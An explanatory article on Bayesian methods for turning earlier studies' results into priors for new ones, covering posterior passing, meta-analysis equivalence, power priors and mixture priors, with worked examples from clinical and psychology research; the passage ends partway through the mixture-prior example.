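# Using the results of earlier studies as prior distributions for new ones

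## How one study's result becomes the next study's prior

Bayesian statistics uses probabilities to describe how plausible each possible value of an unknown quantity is, given the available information. The quantity might be a drug's effect on survival or a teaching method's effect on test scores. An analysis starts with a prior distribution, the probabilities a researcher assigns to the possible values before using the new data. Combining the prior with those data gives the posterior distribution, the updated probabilities. The results of earlier studies of the same question are an obvious source for the prior, and each new study can then update those results. Statisticians, medical researchers, psychologists and philosophers of science disagree about how much of the earlier evidence a prior should contain.

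### Studies analysed as if they were the first

Most researchers leave earlier results out of their calculations when they analyse a new study. If they compare the study with older work at all, they do so in a few paragraphs of discussion.

In medicine, those paragraphs have often cited few of the earlier studies. Robinson and Goodman (2011), in *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research*, examined 1,523 randomized trials published between 1963 and 2004, drawn from 227 meta-analyses, which statistically pool several studies of one question. For each trial report, they counted how many of the earlier trials in the same meta-analysis it cited, leaving out any published within the previous year. The median report cited 21% of them. Weighted by number of participants, the median was 24%, so the omitted trials were not just the small ones. Of the 1,101 reports with at least five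 earlier trials to cite, 254 cited none and 257 cited exactly one. The median number cited was two, regardless of how many earlier trials there were.

Investigators may have known about trials they did not cite, and some may have used them when planning their own. Robinson and Goodman could not find out why authors left trials out. Citation has also improved. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021*, examined 4,003 trials for which a systematic review (a methodical search for and appraisal of all the studies on a question) had been available for at least two years. The share of reports that cited a systematic review rose from 35.5% in 2007 and 2008 to 71.8% in 2020 and 2021.

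*Citation of prior research has increased in introduction and discussion sections* (Moseley, Elkins and Hoderlein, 2017) found that reports of physiotherapy trials increasingly cited a review in the introduction but very rarely integrated their own results with existing research in the discussion. Bayesian methods could integrate them, but according to *Pragmatic randomized controlled trials*, trialists who use these methods mostly prefer priors with minimal influence on the result, partly because they worry about introducing bias.

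### Bayes' rule

The step from prior to posterior follows a rule that carries the name of Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century clergyman. Besides the prior it needs the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the unknown quantity. For each value,

posterior probability = (prior probability × likelihood) ÷ probability of the data

The divisor is the sum of prior times likelihood over all possible values. It serves only to make the posterior probabilities add up to one.

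Brand, Ounsley and colleagues (2019), in *Cumulative Science via Bayesian Posterior Passing*, illustrate the rule with an urn of blue and white pebbles. Either 75% of the pebbles are blue or 75% are white. A researcher has some reason to suspect that most are white, and so sets the prior probabilities at 0.4 for mostly blue and 0.6 for mostly white. The researcher draws a pebble three times, putting it back each time, and gets blue every time. The probability of three blues is 0.75³, or 0.42, if the urn is mostly blue, and 0.25³, or 0.016, if it is mostly white. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.17 and 0.009. Dividing each by their sum gives posterior probabilities of 0.95 for mostly blue and 0.05 for mostly white.

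Suppose a second person draws once from the same urn and gets a white pebble. If this person uses 0.95 and 0.05 as the prior, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of a mostly blue urn to 0.86. Starting from the original 0.4 and 0.6 and entering all four draws at once also gives 0.86. Updating in stages gives the same result as updating all at once, which is the mathematical basis for posterior passing, Brand and colleagues' term for using one study's full posterior as the prior of the next.

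For a longer series of studies, *The Sequential Nature of Science* (2025) writes the same step as

p(θ | y₁, …, yₜ) ∝ p(yₜ | θ) × p(θ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here θ is the unknown quantity, y₁ to yₜ are the results of the studies in order, the vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the posterior from all the earlier studies, used as the prior for study t.

Despite its name, a prior does not have to be set before the data are seen; the formula has no such requirement. Spiegelhalter (2004), in *Incorporating Bayesian Ideas into Health-Care Evaluation*, quotes the statistician David Cox as saying that a prior expresses what the evidence would have been without the data, and that a researcher may in principle work it out afterwards. Cox added that this is dangerous, because seeing the data may influence the researcher's judgement.

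### Combining two estimates

Most research questions have more possible answers than the urn, which had only two possible compositions. A treatment effect, for example, can take any value on a continuous scale, so its prior has to be a curve. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Zondervan-Zwijnenburg, 2019) gives the example of a researcher who wants to estimate the mean IQ in the Netherlands and knows that earlier studies in other European countries found an average of 100. The researcher might choose as a prior a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred at 100 with a standard deviation of 10, which puts about 95% of the probability between 80 and 120. A researcher who was less sure that the other countries were relevant would choose a wider curve.

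The new data usually arrive as an estimate with a standard error, which measures how far the estimate would typically stray from its average by chance if somebody repeated the study many times. Spiegelhalter points out that anyone with these two numbers from an ordinary statistical package can treat them as a normal likelihood and apply Bayes' rule by hand. The calculation is easiest in terms of precision, which is one divided by the squared standard error for the new estimate, or by the squared standard deviation for the prior. Halving the standard error multiplies the precision by four, and usually takes about four times as many participants.

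When prior and likelihood are both normal, the posterior is normal too, and

posterior precision = prior precision + precision of the new estimate

posterior mean = (prior precision × prior mean + new precision × new estimate) ÷ posterior precision

The posterior precision is the sum of the precisions of the old and new estimates, and the posterior mean is the average of those estimates weighted by their precisions. The posterior standard deviation is one divided by the square root of the posterior precision. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean, and it contains the true value with 95% probability if the prior and the model are right. For a conventional confidence interval, 95% is instead the share of such intervals that would contain the true value over a long run of studies.

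An invented example shows the formula at work. Study 1 finds an effect of 0.50, in standard-deviation units, with a standard error of 0.20. Study 2 finds 0.10 with a standard error of 0.10. If each study compares two groups of equal size, those standard errors correspond to roughly 100 participants in study 1 and 400 in study 2. The researchers in study 1 had nothing to go on and used a vague prior, one so wide that the data decide the result almost alone. Their posterior therefore has a mean of 0.50 and a precision of 1 ÷ 0.20², which is 25. The precision of study 2 is 1 ÷ 0.10², or 100. With study 1 as the prior for study 2, the posterior precision is 125 and the posterior mean is

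(25 × 0.50 + 100 × 0.10) ÷ 125 = 0.18

| Analysis | Estimate | Standard error | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 alone | 0.50 | 0.20 | 25 | 0.11 to 0.89 |
| Study 2 alone | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100 | -0.10 to 0.30 |
| Study 2 with study 1 as prior | 0.18 | 0.089 | 125 | 0.005 to 0.355 |

Study 1 supplies a fifth of the total precision, which is enough to change the conclusion. Study 2 alone is inconclusive, because its interval runs from below zero to well above it. Under a vague prior, the probability that the effect is positive is about 84%. Using study 1 as the prior raises that probability to about 98% and gives an interval that excludes zero, even though study 2's estimate was only a fifth the size of study 1's. A researcher who had believed study 1 would have to lower the estimate from 0.50 to 0.18, but the probability of a positive effect would fall only from about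 99% to about 98%. The estimate falls by almost two thirds, but the standard error falls by more than half, so the interval still just excludes zero.

### What the calculation assumes

*The Sequential Nature of Science* shows that updating across studies requires a model connecting the unknown quantity to the data from every study in the series. The figure of 0.18 comes from the simplest available model, which makes four assumptions that the arithmetic does not show.

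Both studies must estimate the same quantity. If study 1 recruited students and study 2 recruited pensioners, the true effect might differ between the two groups, and 0.18 would then not be a good estimate for either. The studies' errors must also be independent. If both had used the same control group, an unlucky draw of controls would have pushed both estimates in the same direction, and adding the precisions would have counted part of the information twice.

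The remaining assumptions concern only study 1. Its estimate must be unbiased, meaning its errors would average to zero over many repetitions of the study. Publication bias, the greater chance that positive or significant results are published, is a common reason to doubt this. The study's standard error of 0.20 must also account for all the uncertainty in the estimate.

In this example, a small error in study 1 is enough to change the conclusion. The combined interval would include zero again if an unbiased version of study 1 would have found 0.45 instead of 0.50, or if the estimate were sound but the correct standard error were 0.21.

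### Priors from data and priors from experts

Earlier studies are only one source of prior information. Spiegelhalter distinguishes "evidence-based" priors, which summarise the available data, from "clinical" priors, which record expert opinion.

Two British cancer trials that began in 1990 compared CHART, a radiotherapy schedule that packs many small doses into twelve consecutive days, with conventional radiotherapy. Before the trials started, the statisticians collected clinicians' opinions about CHART's likely effect, eleven for lung cancer and nine for head-and-neck cancer, and averaged them to form a clinical prior for each disease. Both averages were a reduction of around 25% in the hazard, which is the rate at which patients die or, in the head-and-neck trial, die or relapse. The prior for lung cancer carried as much information as a trial in which about 74 patients had died. The lung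 trial found a reduction of 24%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 37%. The head-and-neck trial found a reduction of 5%, with an interval from a 21% reduction to a 14% increase. The clinicians had been about right on lung cancer but much too hopeful on head-and-neck cancer, and an outsider could not have told from the priors which one would be accurate.

Spiegelhalter argues for building priors from data because conclusions that rest heavily on beliefs nobody can support objectively will not convince many people. Regulators have accepted some priors of this kind. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance for drug companies, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), describes one from the final-stage trial of Rebyota, a treatment made from donated gut bacteria that prevents a recurrent bowel infection. The trial's main analysis formally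 incorporated data from a smaller, earlier trial, and the agency approved the product in 2022.

A prior can also come from a much wider body of data than the studies of a single treatment. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) uses more than 20,000 randomized trials of all kinds from the database of Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews in medicine. It estimates the distribution of true effects relative to the standard errors of their estimates, and proposes that distribution as a prior for any single trial. It also acknowledges that a Bayesian may want a more specific prior than this broad average.

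Using earlier data still requires judgement about which studies are relevant and how good they are, and a company could be tempted to pick the ones that favour its drug. The FDA therefore asks companies to set their rules for selecting evidence before they search for it, and to consider evidence against the treatment as well as for it. It also suggests that a formal survey of experts may sometimes help decide how much weight to give the earlier data.

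People who accept the arithmetic still disagree on that last question, and there are four main views. Supporters of posterior passing would use the full result of study 1 as the prior for study 2, as the calculation above did. Others would use study 1 but give it less than its full weight, in case it is misleading or not quite relevant. A third group treats the two studies as related but different, and lets the between-study variation, the spread of true effects from one study to another, determine how much the first contributes to the second. Finally, many researchers would analyse study 2 on its own, with a vague prior or none, and leave the combining to a later meta-analysis.

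## The case for carrying the whole earlier result forward

The statistician Dennis Lindley summarized posterior passing as "today's posterior is tomorrow's prior." Its supporters would give study 1 its full weight and report the combined effect of 0.18. They argue that study 1 is evidence about the effect, and that researchers should use the evidence they have.

### The principle of total evidence

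The general rule behind this argument is the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out in 1950. As Schurz (2024) states it in *The Principle of Total Evidence*, the principle requires anyone estimating the probability of a hypothesis to take into account all the relevant evidence they have.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts a challenge that the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised in 1957 to the view that a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some body of evidence. On that view, each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. In the invented example, the probability of a positive effect is 84% given study 2 alone and 98% given both studies, and both figures are correct. Ayer's question is why anyone should prefer the second, as the rule requires.

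In a 1967 note, the statistician I. J. Good imagined a person who must choose between several actions and can first make a free observation. The person ranks actions by expected utility, which is the average value of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Good proved that observing first never has a lower expected utility than choosing at once, and has a higher one whenever some possible observation would change the choice.

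Schurz illustrates the proof with a walker deciding whether to pack an umbrella. The chance of rain is 20%. Packing the umbrella is worth 3 if it rains and -1 if it stays dry, and leaving it at home is worth 0 either way. Without checking a barometer, the walker leaves it at home, because packing it has an expected utility of 0.2 × 3 - 0.8 × 1 = -0.2. If the barometer has fallen, the chance of rain is 95% and the expected utility of packing it rises to 2.8. If the barometer has not fallen, the chance of rain is 15% and the walker should still leave the umbrella at home. These figures imply that the barometer falls on one day in sixteen, so checking it raises the walker's expected utility from 0 to 2.8 ÷ 16, or about 0.18.

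The general proof works in the same way. If E₁, E₂ and so on are the possible observations, A₁, A₂ and so on are the possible actions, and EU is expected utility, then

Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) × EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

On the left, the person picks the best action for each observation, while on the right they don't look and must pick one action for every case. Choosing case by case can never do worse on average, because the person can still choose that one action every time.

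Carnap's principle concerns evidence a person already has, whereas Good's theorem concerns whether to gather more. Good replied that consulting a record is an observation, so the theorem also applies to existing evidence, provided consulting it takes almost no time or money. Reading the report of study 1 takes far less of both than running study 2.

The theorem has conditions. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its general conclusion "clearly false". Schurz regards negligible cost as the only essential assumption, and thinks some of the counterexamples, including Schwarz's first, depend on violating it. A more important limitation for a researcher is that the theorem's expected utility uses the researcher's own probabilities, so one who misjudges the reliability of study 1 can be worse off for having used it.

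Good's argument also doesn't settle how much study 1 should count. A researcher's total evidence includes what they know about that study's design, its participants and how it came to be published. The principle therefore rules out ignoring study 1, but it supports using the full precision of 25 only if nothing else the researcher knows gives reason to doubt that figure.

### Why the order of the studies does not matter

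For a researcher who does accept each study at face value, the mathematics is tidy. Pritsker (2021), in *Comparing Bayesian Posterior Passing with Meta-analysis*, writes out the posterior at the end of a chain of k studies:

final posterior ∝ initial prior × likelihood from study 1 × … × likelihood from study k

Adding a study multiplies the result by that study's likelihood. The order of the studies therefore doesn't affect the final result, and neither does adding them one at a time rather than all together. In the invented example, starting with study 2 and then adding study 1 would again give 0.18.

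*Meta-analysis of Bayesian analyses* (2019) contrasts Bayesian updating with Jeffrey's rule, a method for learning from uncertain evidence. Unlike in Bayesian updating, the order of successive updates under Jeffrey's rule can change the answer.

The formula contains the initial prior only once. If two teams start at the same time and both use the posterior from study 1 as their prior, multiplying their posteriors would count study 1 twice. Pritsker's solution uses one team's posterior as the prior and combines it with the other team's likelihood, which contains only that team's new data. The same method can add older studies that were never part of the chain.

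### How researchers pass a posterior on

Except in simple cases like the invented example, a Bayesian analysis rarely produces a posterior as a formula. The software usually returns thousands of values sampled from it, and the next team needs a curve to use as its prior. The simplest method Brand and colleagues suggest is to use a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the samples. If the samples average 5.3 with a standard deviation of 0.8, those two numbers define the new prior.

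A normal curve can fit samples badly. Brand and colleagues show 50,000 samples that are all positive and have a long upper tail. The matching normal curve gives some probability to negative values, while a gamma distribution, a skewed curve confined to positive values, fits the samples closely.

When the new study differs in design from the old one, Brand and colleagues recommend widening the prior. They think the two experiments need not be identical as long as both address the same theoretical effect. In their numerical example, they increase the standard deviation from 0.8 to 8 as a precaution against a badly fitting curve. This leaves the prior with a hundredth of its original precision. A milder widening can still matter. In the invented example, doubling study 1's standard error to 0.40 would lower the combined estimate from 0.18 to 0.12, and its interval would include zero. Brand and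 colleagues give no formula for how much to widen the prior. They leave that to researchers' judgement and peer review, and suggest reporting how the conclusions change under different priors.

Most published studies are not Bayesian, so they have no posterior to pass on. Brand and colleagues suggest using the published estimate as the mean of the prior and choosing a variance to match the researcher's uncertainty. Pritsker objects that this variance is hard to choose and would instead enter the published estimate and its standard error as a likelihood. With a vague initial prior, this amounts to the way study 1 was used in the invented example.

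It matters that the next researcher receives a whole distribution and not only a conclusion. The term "posterior passing" comes from 2009 work by the psychologists Aaron Beppu and Thomas Griffiths, which *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony* (Whalen, Maurits and colleagues, 2014) describes. Beppu and Griffiths studied chains of learners, each of whom received some data from the world and something from the previous learner. In one version, the previous learner picked a hypothesis and generated examples from it, which the next learner could not tell apart from real data. Learners at the end of these chains did no better than people working alone. In the other version, learners passed on their full posterior. This was mathematically equivalent to passing on all the data that anyone in the chain had seen, and learners far down the chain reached the truth however little data each had collected.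 Experiments with human participants found the same difference.

Whalen and colleagues tested an intermediate case with 927 people, recruited online and arranged in 45 chains. Each person sorted eight blocks into two categories after seeing noisy tests of two, four or six of them. They also saw the previous person's complete answer, but not how sure that person had been. Accuracy improved along the chains, but only to a limited extent in most conditions. A journal article that reports only whether an effect was significant gives the next researcher even less information.

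### Sixty experiments in a row

Brand and colleagues simulated a whole research literature to test how posterior passing would perform. They modelled the simulation on research into stereotype threat, the idea that reminding people of a negative stereotype about their group makes them perform worse. Whether this happens was still unsettled after more than 100 papers and seven meta-analyses.

Brand and colleagues began each run of their simulation with a population of one million people, half of each sex, who varied in ability. They then simulated 60 experiments. For each one, they drew 80 people, assigned 20 of each sex to a control group and 20 of each sex to an experimental group, and gave everyone 25 questions with two possible answers. The experimental condition affected only one sex. They tried five effect sizes, from 0 to 2 on a log-odds scale, where an effect of 2 raises an average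 person's chance of a correct answer from 50% to 88%. They combined these with five levels of variation in ability and ran each of the 25 combinations 20 times, for a total of 500 runs and 30,000 experiments.

Brand and colleagues then analysed every experiment in four ways. Three of the methods treated each experiment as if it were the first: an analysis of variance (the standard test in this field), a mixed model that allows for differences between participants, and a Bayesian version of the mixed model with vague priors. The fourth used the Bayesian model with a deliberately crude form of posterior passing, which passed on only the effect of interest, summarised as a normal curve. As a benchmark, they also analysed the pooled data from all 60 experiments.

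Estimates from the separate analyses scattered around the true effect and got no closer to it as the series went on. When the effect was small and people varied a lot, these analyses produced the mixture of positive and negative findings typical of a disputed literature. Posterior passing converged on the true effect within 10 to 15 experiments and was almost indistinguishable from the pooled analysis on every measure. The Bayesian model with vague priors did no better than its non-Bayesian counterpart, so the improvement came from passing the posterior and not from Bayesian methods as such.

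| Analysis | False positives when the true effect was zero |
|---|---|
| Analysis of variance | 304 of 6,000 experiments (5.1%) |
| Mixed model | 341 of 6,000 experiments (5.7%) |
| Bayesian mixed model, vague priors | 304 of 6,000 experiments (5.1%) |
| Posterior passing, final result | 2 of 100 runs |
| All data pooled | 1 of 100 runs |

The last two rows of the table count something different from the others, so their better figures are not directly comparable. A 95% interval should wrongly exclude zero about 5% of the time however much data goes into it, and 2 in 100 is too small a count to distinguish from that rate. The advantage of the methods in those rows is that a run of 60 experiments ends with one answer, whereas separate analyses leave about three false positives for readers to argue over. The count for posterior passing also leaves out errors made before the end of a run. In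 one run, an unusual ninth dataset produced a false positive under every method, but posterior passing no longer gave one by the end.

Brand and colleagues left two common problems out of the simulation, publication bias and differences between studies. Every result entered the chain, and all 60 experiments in a run drew on the same population, used the same design and had the same true effect. Brand and colleagues think posterior passing could worsen publication bias if researchers passed on only their positive results, or reduce it by giving null results an obvious use.

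### The equivalence with meta-analysis

Brand and colleagues concluded that posterior passing reduces the need for traditional meta-analysis. Pritsker replied that posterior passing is itself a fixed-effect meta-analysis.

A fixed-effect meta-analysis assumes that all the studies share one true effect and that their estimates differ only through sampling error. A Bayesian version multiplies a prior by the likelihoods of all the studies. Posterior passing does the same multiplication one study at a time, so it gives the same posterior if it starts from the same prior. With a vague prior, a fixed-effect meta-analysis of the two invented studies would also give 0.18.

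This makes the simulation's result less surprising. The simulation met the assumptions of a fixed-effect analysis exactly, so posterior passing was bound to match pooling closely. Brand and colleagues did show that very little is lost when a crude normal summary is passed along 60 times.

Because of this equivalence, posterior passing also has the known weaknesses of fixed-effect meta-analysis. Unless adjusted, it does not account for publication bias. If true effects vary between studies, the posterior will be too narrow, overstating how much is known, and Pritsker considers it implausible in most settings that they don't vary. Pritsker offers modified versions for both problems, including a random-effects model that lets the true effect vary.

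Pritsker also has practical objections. To match a good meta-analysis, every team would have to search the literature, include the studies outside the chain and repair any forks, and at that point it might as well do a meta-analysis. Pritsker also expects that chains would not end disputes, such as the one Brand and colleagues cite over whether women's preferences in men change over the menstrual cycle, where two meta-analyses reached opposite conclusions although they shared many studies. Researchers who disagree about which studies to include would build rival chains. This seems right, because posterior passing requires the same decisions about inclusion as meta-analysis.

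The remaining argument is that a reader of study 2 would learn immediately what both studies show together, without waiting for someone to write a review. Pritsker also sees a use, especially in large replication projects, for a compromise in which a new study takes the posterior of the latest meta-analysis as its prior.

### Two datasets on cognitive control

Dudey and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Hierarchical Bayesian Regression for experimental psychology*. Two groups of online volunteers, 178 people in 2018 and 185 in 2020, did the same set of attention and memory tasks. Dudey and colleagues analysed the 2018 data with vague priors, then used the mean and standard error of each 2018 estimate to define a normal prior for the 2020 data.

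In one task, people see two letters in turn and must give a particular response to an X only if an A came before it. They tend to make mistakes when an X follows some other letter. The researchers expected fewer of these errors with either "proactive" training to prepare as soon as the first letter appears or a "reactive" warning just before the second. With both years combined, proactive training lowered the log odds of the extra errors by 0.43 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.70), and the reactive warning lowered them by 0.52 (0.22 to 0.82).

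To check whether the two years agreed, Dudey and colleagues divided the height of the posterior curve at the 2018 estimate by the height of the prior curve at the same point. A ratio above one means the new data made the old estimate more credible. The ratio for proactive training was 1.44, close to the value of about 1.41 expected when two equally precise datasets agree perfectly, so the estimated effect hardly changed. The ratio for the reactive warning was 0.66, because the 2020 data showed a larger effect than the 2018 data. The probability that the warning reduced errors rose from 92.1% to 99.96%.

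Dudey and colleagues interpret the second ratio as a lack of consistency, and note that the two groups did the sessions in different orders. But the evidence for a real difference is weak. If the two datasets are equally precise, a ratio of 0.66 corresponds to a gap of about 1.2 standard errors, and sampling error alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

The prior also helped settle a question about the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in, and the word may name a different colour. The researchers expected proactive control to slow responses slightly when word and colour matched. Under a conventional normal model, the 2018 estimate was 8.92 milliseconds with a standard error of 5.37, and the interval included zero. With that estimate as the prior, the 2020 analysis gave 11.55 milliseconds with a standard error of 3.88 and an interval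 from 3.98 to 19.21.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the prior. Response times have a long upper tail, and a model that allowed for this skew gave a standard error of 3.03 from the 2018 data alone, which is smaller than the normal model gave with both years. Dudey and colleagues also acknowledge that a mean and a standard error may not fully represent the original data, and that combining the raw datasets could be more accurate. However, the summary can still be used when the raw data are unavailable.

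### How later data wash out a wrong prior

Study 1 might have been wrong, but supporters of posterior passing can argue that later data will outweigh the prior and correct the error. Whalen and colleagues describe the underlying theorem as a basic result in Bayesian learning: as data accumulate, the posterior probability of the correct hypothesis tends to one. Two researchers who start from very different priors will therefore end up agreeing if they see enough of the same data.

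The theorem requires the prior to give some probability to values around the truth, since Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. Lindley named the advice to avoid such zeros Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. The data must also distinguish between the possible values, and information about the same unknown quantity must keep arriving. The model must be right too. If every study in a chain overstates the effect by 0.10, the posterior will concentrate ever more tightly around a value 0.10 too high.

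Even when all of this holds, the theorem describes only what happens in the long run. How long it takes to correct a wrong result depends on how precise that result appeared to be. Suppose the true effect in the invented example is zero and a flaw in study 1 produced its estimate of 0.50, with a standard error of 0.20. One study of study 2's size with an estimate of exactly zero would bring the combined estimate down to 0.10, with an interval that includes zero, and ten such studies would bring it down to 0.01. But if the same flawed estimate had come from about 1,600 people, with a standard error of 0.05, the interval would exclude zero until 101 studies of study 2's size, with about 40,000 participants in total, had averaged exactly zero.

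## The case for giving earlier results less weight

A precise but flawed result can mislead later researchers for a long time if they accept it at face value. Some statisticians would therefore keep the earlier study as evidence but give it less than full weight.

### A heart-attack trial and its predecessors

In *Placing Trials in Context Using Bayesian Analysis*, Brophy and Joseph (1995) gave the evidence from earlier trials several different reduced weights when they analysed GUSTO, a trial of drugs that dissolve the clots behind heart attacks. Fewer patients in GUSTO died on tissue plasminogen activator (t-PA) than on streptokinase, which cost about a tenth as much, and the difference was highly significant. Two earlier trials, GISSI-2 and ISIS-3, had compared the drugs in about 48,000 patients without finding a clear advantage for either.

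| Trial | Deaths on streptokinase | Deaths on t-PA |
|---|---|---|
| GISSI-2 | 929 of 10,396 (8.9%) | 993 of 10,372 (9.6%) |
| ISIS-3 | 1,455 of 13,780 (10.6%) | 1,418 of 13,746 (10.3%) |
| GUSTO | 1,473 of 20,173 (7.3%) | 652 of 10,343 (6.3%) |

The earlier trials may not have tested the same treatment as GUSTO. Doctors in GUSTO gave t-PA on an accelerated schedule and used intravenous heparin, a drug that prevents new clots, more aggressively. ISIS-3 had also used a slightly different form of t-PA. Brophy and Joseph therefore counted each patient in the earlier trials as 100%, 50%, 10% or 0% of a GUSTO patient, and for each weighting calculated the probability that t-PA lowers mortality more than streptokinase. The middle column of the next table gives their results.

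| Weight of the earlier trials | Probability that t-PA is better, as published | The same, from the differences within each trial |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| 0% | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

A doctor who fully accepted the earlier trials would conclude from the published figures that t-PA was probably worse than streptokinase, while one who ignored those trials would be almost certain that it was better. But much of this difference comes from how Brophy and Joseph combined the trials. Their figures match what one gets by adding up all the patients and deaths for each drug. This makes streptokinase look better than it was, because death rates were lower in GUSTO than in the earlier trials and GUSTO had twice as many patients on streptokinase as on t-PA. A meta-analysis would instead combine the differences between the drugs within each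 trial. The right-hand column shows the results of this method, with t-PA probably better however much one discounts the earlier trials.

The weight given to the earlier trials still matters to whether t-PA was worth its price. GUSTO's investigators had set one life saved per 100 patients as the smallest worthwhile benefit. Brophy and Joseph put the probability of a benefit that large at 48% from GUSTO alone, and at well under 1% with the earlier trials at half weight. Using the within-trial differences instead gives about 50% and 3%. Brophy and Joseph's advice to be cautious about adopting t-PA therefore still holds after the correction, at least for anyone who gives the earlier trials half weight.

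### The power prior

In 2000 the statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen gave this kind of discount a general form, the power prior:

power prior ∝ (likelihood of the earlier data)ᵃ × initial prior

The power a lies between 0 and 1. If participants are independent, the earlier study's likelihood is the product of one factor per person. A power of 0.5 replaces each factor with its square root, so two earlier participants count as much as one new one. In general, as Alt, Chen and colleagues explain in *hdbayes* (2025), an earlier study of n participants counts as a × n new participants. A power of 1 gives posterior passing, and a power of 0 leaves only the initial prior, which is usually vague.

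When the earlier result is a normal estimate, the power multiplies its precision. In the invented example, a power of 0.5 lowers the precision of study 1 from 25 to 12.5, and the combined estimate becomes

(12.5 × 0.50 + 100 × 0.10) ÷ 112.5 = 0.144

The 95% interval runs from -0.04 to 0.33 and includes zero, unlike the interval with study 1 at full weight. The probability of a positive effect falls from about 98% to about 94%.

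Brand and colleagues advise widening the prior, which has the same effect. Doubling its standard error, for example, is equivalent to raising the earlier study's likelihood to the power of 0.25.

A power prior treats study 1 as less precise but leaves its estimate at 0.50, whatever power is chosen. This suits a researcher who doubts that study 1 is relevant, or who suspects an error but cannot tell its direction. A researcher who thinks study 1 overstated the effect has reason to lower the estimate itself.

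### Letting the data choose the discount

A researcher who does not know which power to use can look at how well the two studies agree. The crudest method, test-then-pool, discards the earlier results if they differ significantly from the new ones and pools the two studies fully if they do not. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PPD-CPP*, criticise this "all-or-none" approach. In the invented example, the estimates differ by 0.40 with a standard error of 0.22, which is not significant at the 5% level, so the researcher would pool the studies and report 0.18. If study 1 had found 0.55 instead of 0.50, the difference would be significant and the researcher would report 0.10, so slightly stronger earlier evidence for an effect would nearly halve the estimate.

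The normalised power prior avoids this jump by treating the power as another unknown quantity. The researcher gives it a prior, often one that makes all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, and uses Bayes' rule to update the power and the effect together.

The word "normalised" refers to a correction that stops the method from giving arbitrary answers. Suppose the earlier data are 10 successes in 20 attempts. One researcher writes down the probability of that exact sequence of successes and failures, and another writes down the probability of 10 successes in any order. The second probability is 184,756 times the first, whatever the true success rate, because there are that many possible orders. This factor cancels when the power, a, is fixed. When a varies, the factor becomes 184,756ᵃ, which rises from 1 at a = 0 to 184,756 at a = 1, so the second researcher would start with a much stronger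 preference for high powers, although both have the same data. *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) identifies this as a violation of the likelihood principle, under which such constants should make no difference. The correction divides the power prior, at each value of a, by its total over all possible effects. That total contains the same factor, so the factor cancels again.

Even with this correction, the data provide surprisingly little information about the power. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) examined two trials that compared the antibiotics fidaxomicin and vancomycin for a bowel infection. The trials had risk ratios of 1.17 and 1.16, with equal standard errors on the log scale. Pawel and colleagues gave every power the same prior probability, and the posterior for the power hardly differed from this prior,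 even though such close agreement should intuitively favour values near 1.

They then proved that this is a general feature of the method for normal data. Even if the two estimates are identical and the new study is infinitely large, a uniform prior for the power becomes a posterior distribution with a mean of only 0.6, and the probability that the power exceeds one half rises from 50% to about 65%. Disagreement between the estimates can push the power only slowly towards zero. When an infinitely precise new estimate lies three standard errors from the old one, the most probable power is still about 0.1.

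In the invented example, the average power after study 2 is about 0.48, and it would have been about 0.59 if study 2 had found exactly 0.50. Most of the discount comes from the prior on the power, although the method is supposed to learn it from the data. Pawel and colleagues suggest that this is because judging agreement between studies depends on the number of studies, and here there are only two, however many participants each has.

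*ANPP* (2024) describes a different problem with very large datasets. As both studies grow, any difference between them, however trivial, eventually drives the power in the normalised power prior to zero. A researcher might be happy to combine two trials whose true effects differ by 0.01, but with enough participants this prior would give the earlier trial almost no weight.

Pawel and colleagues still consider the method useful because it can discount conflicting data heavily. They suggest that researchers who want to borrow more when studies agree either fix the power from outside knowledge or use a prior that favours high values. A third option, empirical Bayes, picks the single power under which the new result is most probable. In the invented example, this power is about 0.27, which gives an estimate of 0.125. If the studies agreed exactly, the power would be 1. Wang and colleagues instead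 calculate the power from a measure of how well the earlier data predict individual observations in the new study.

Commensurate priors assume that the true effect in the new study is near the true effect in the old one, and put a prior on the typical size of the difference between them. If that difference had a standard deviation of 0.20 in the invented example, the prior for study 2 would have a variance of 0.20² + 0.20², or 0.08. A power of 0.5 produces the same prior.

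Most of these methods apply the same discount to everyone in the earlier study. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) also describes a prior that estimates which earlier participants resemble the new ones and borrows mainly from them. This prior needs the raw data, which most published studies do not provide.

### The mixture prior

A mixture prior allows for two possibilities: study 1 may be a good guide to the effect in study 2, or it may be no guide at all. Macrì-Demartino, Egidi and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture priors for replication studies*, write it as

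mixture prior = w × informative prior + (1 - w) × vague prior

Here w is the starting weight on the informative part. In the invented example, that part is the posterior from study 1, a normal curve with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20. Suppose the vague part has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two parts start with equal weights.

The researcher first updates each part separately, as if it were the whole prior. Combining the informative part with study 2 gives 0.18, as before. The vague part adds almost nothing to study 2 and gives 0.099.

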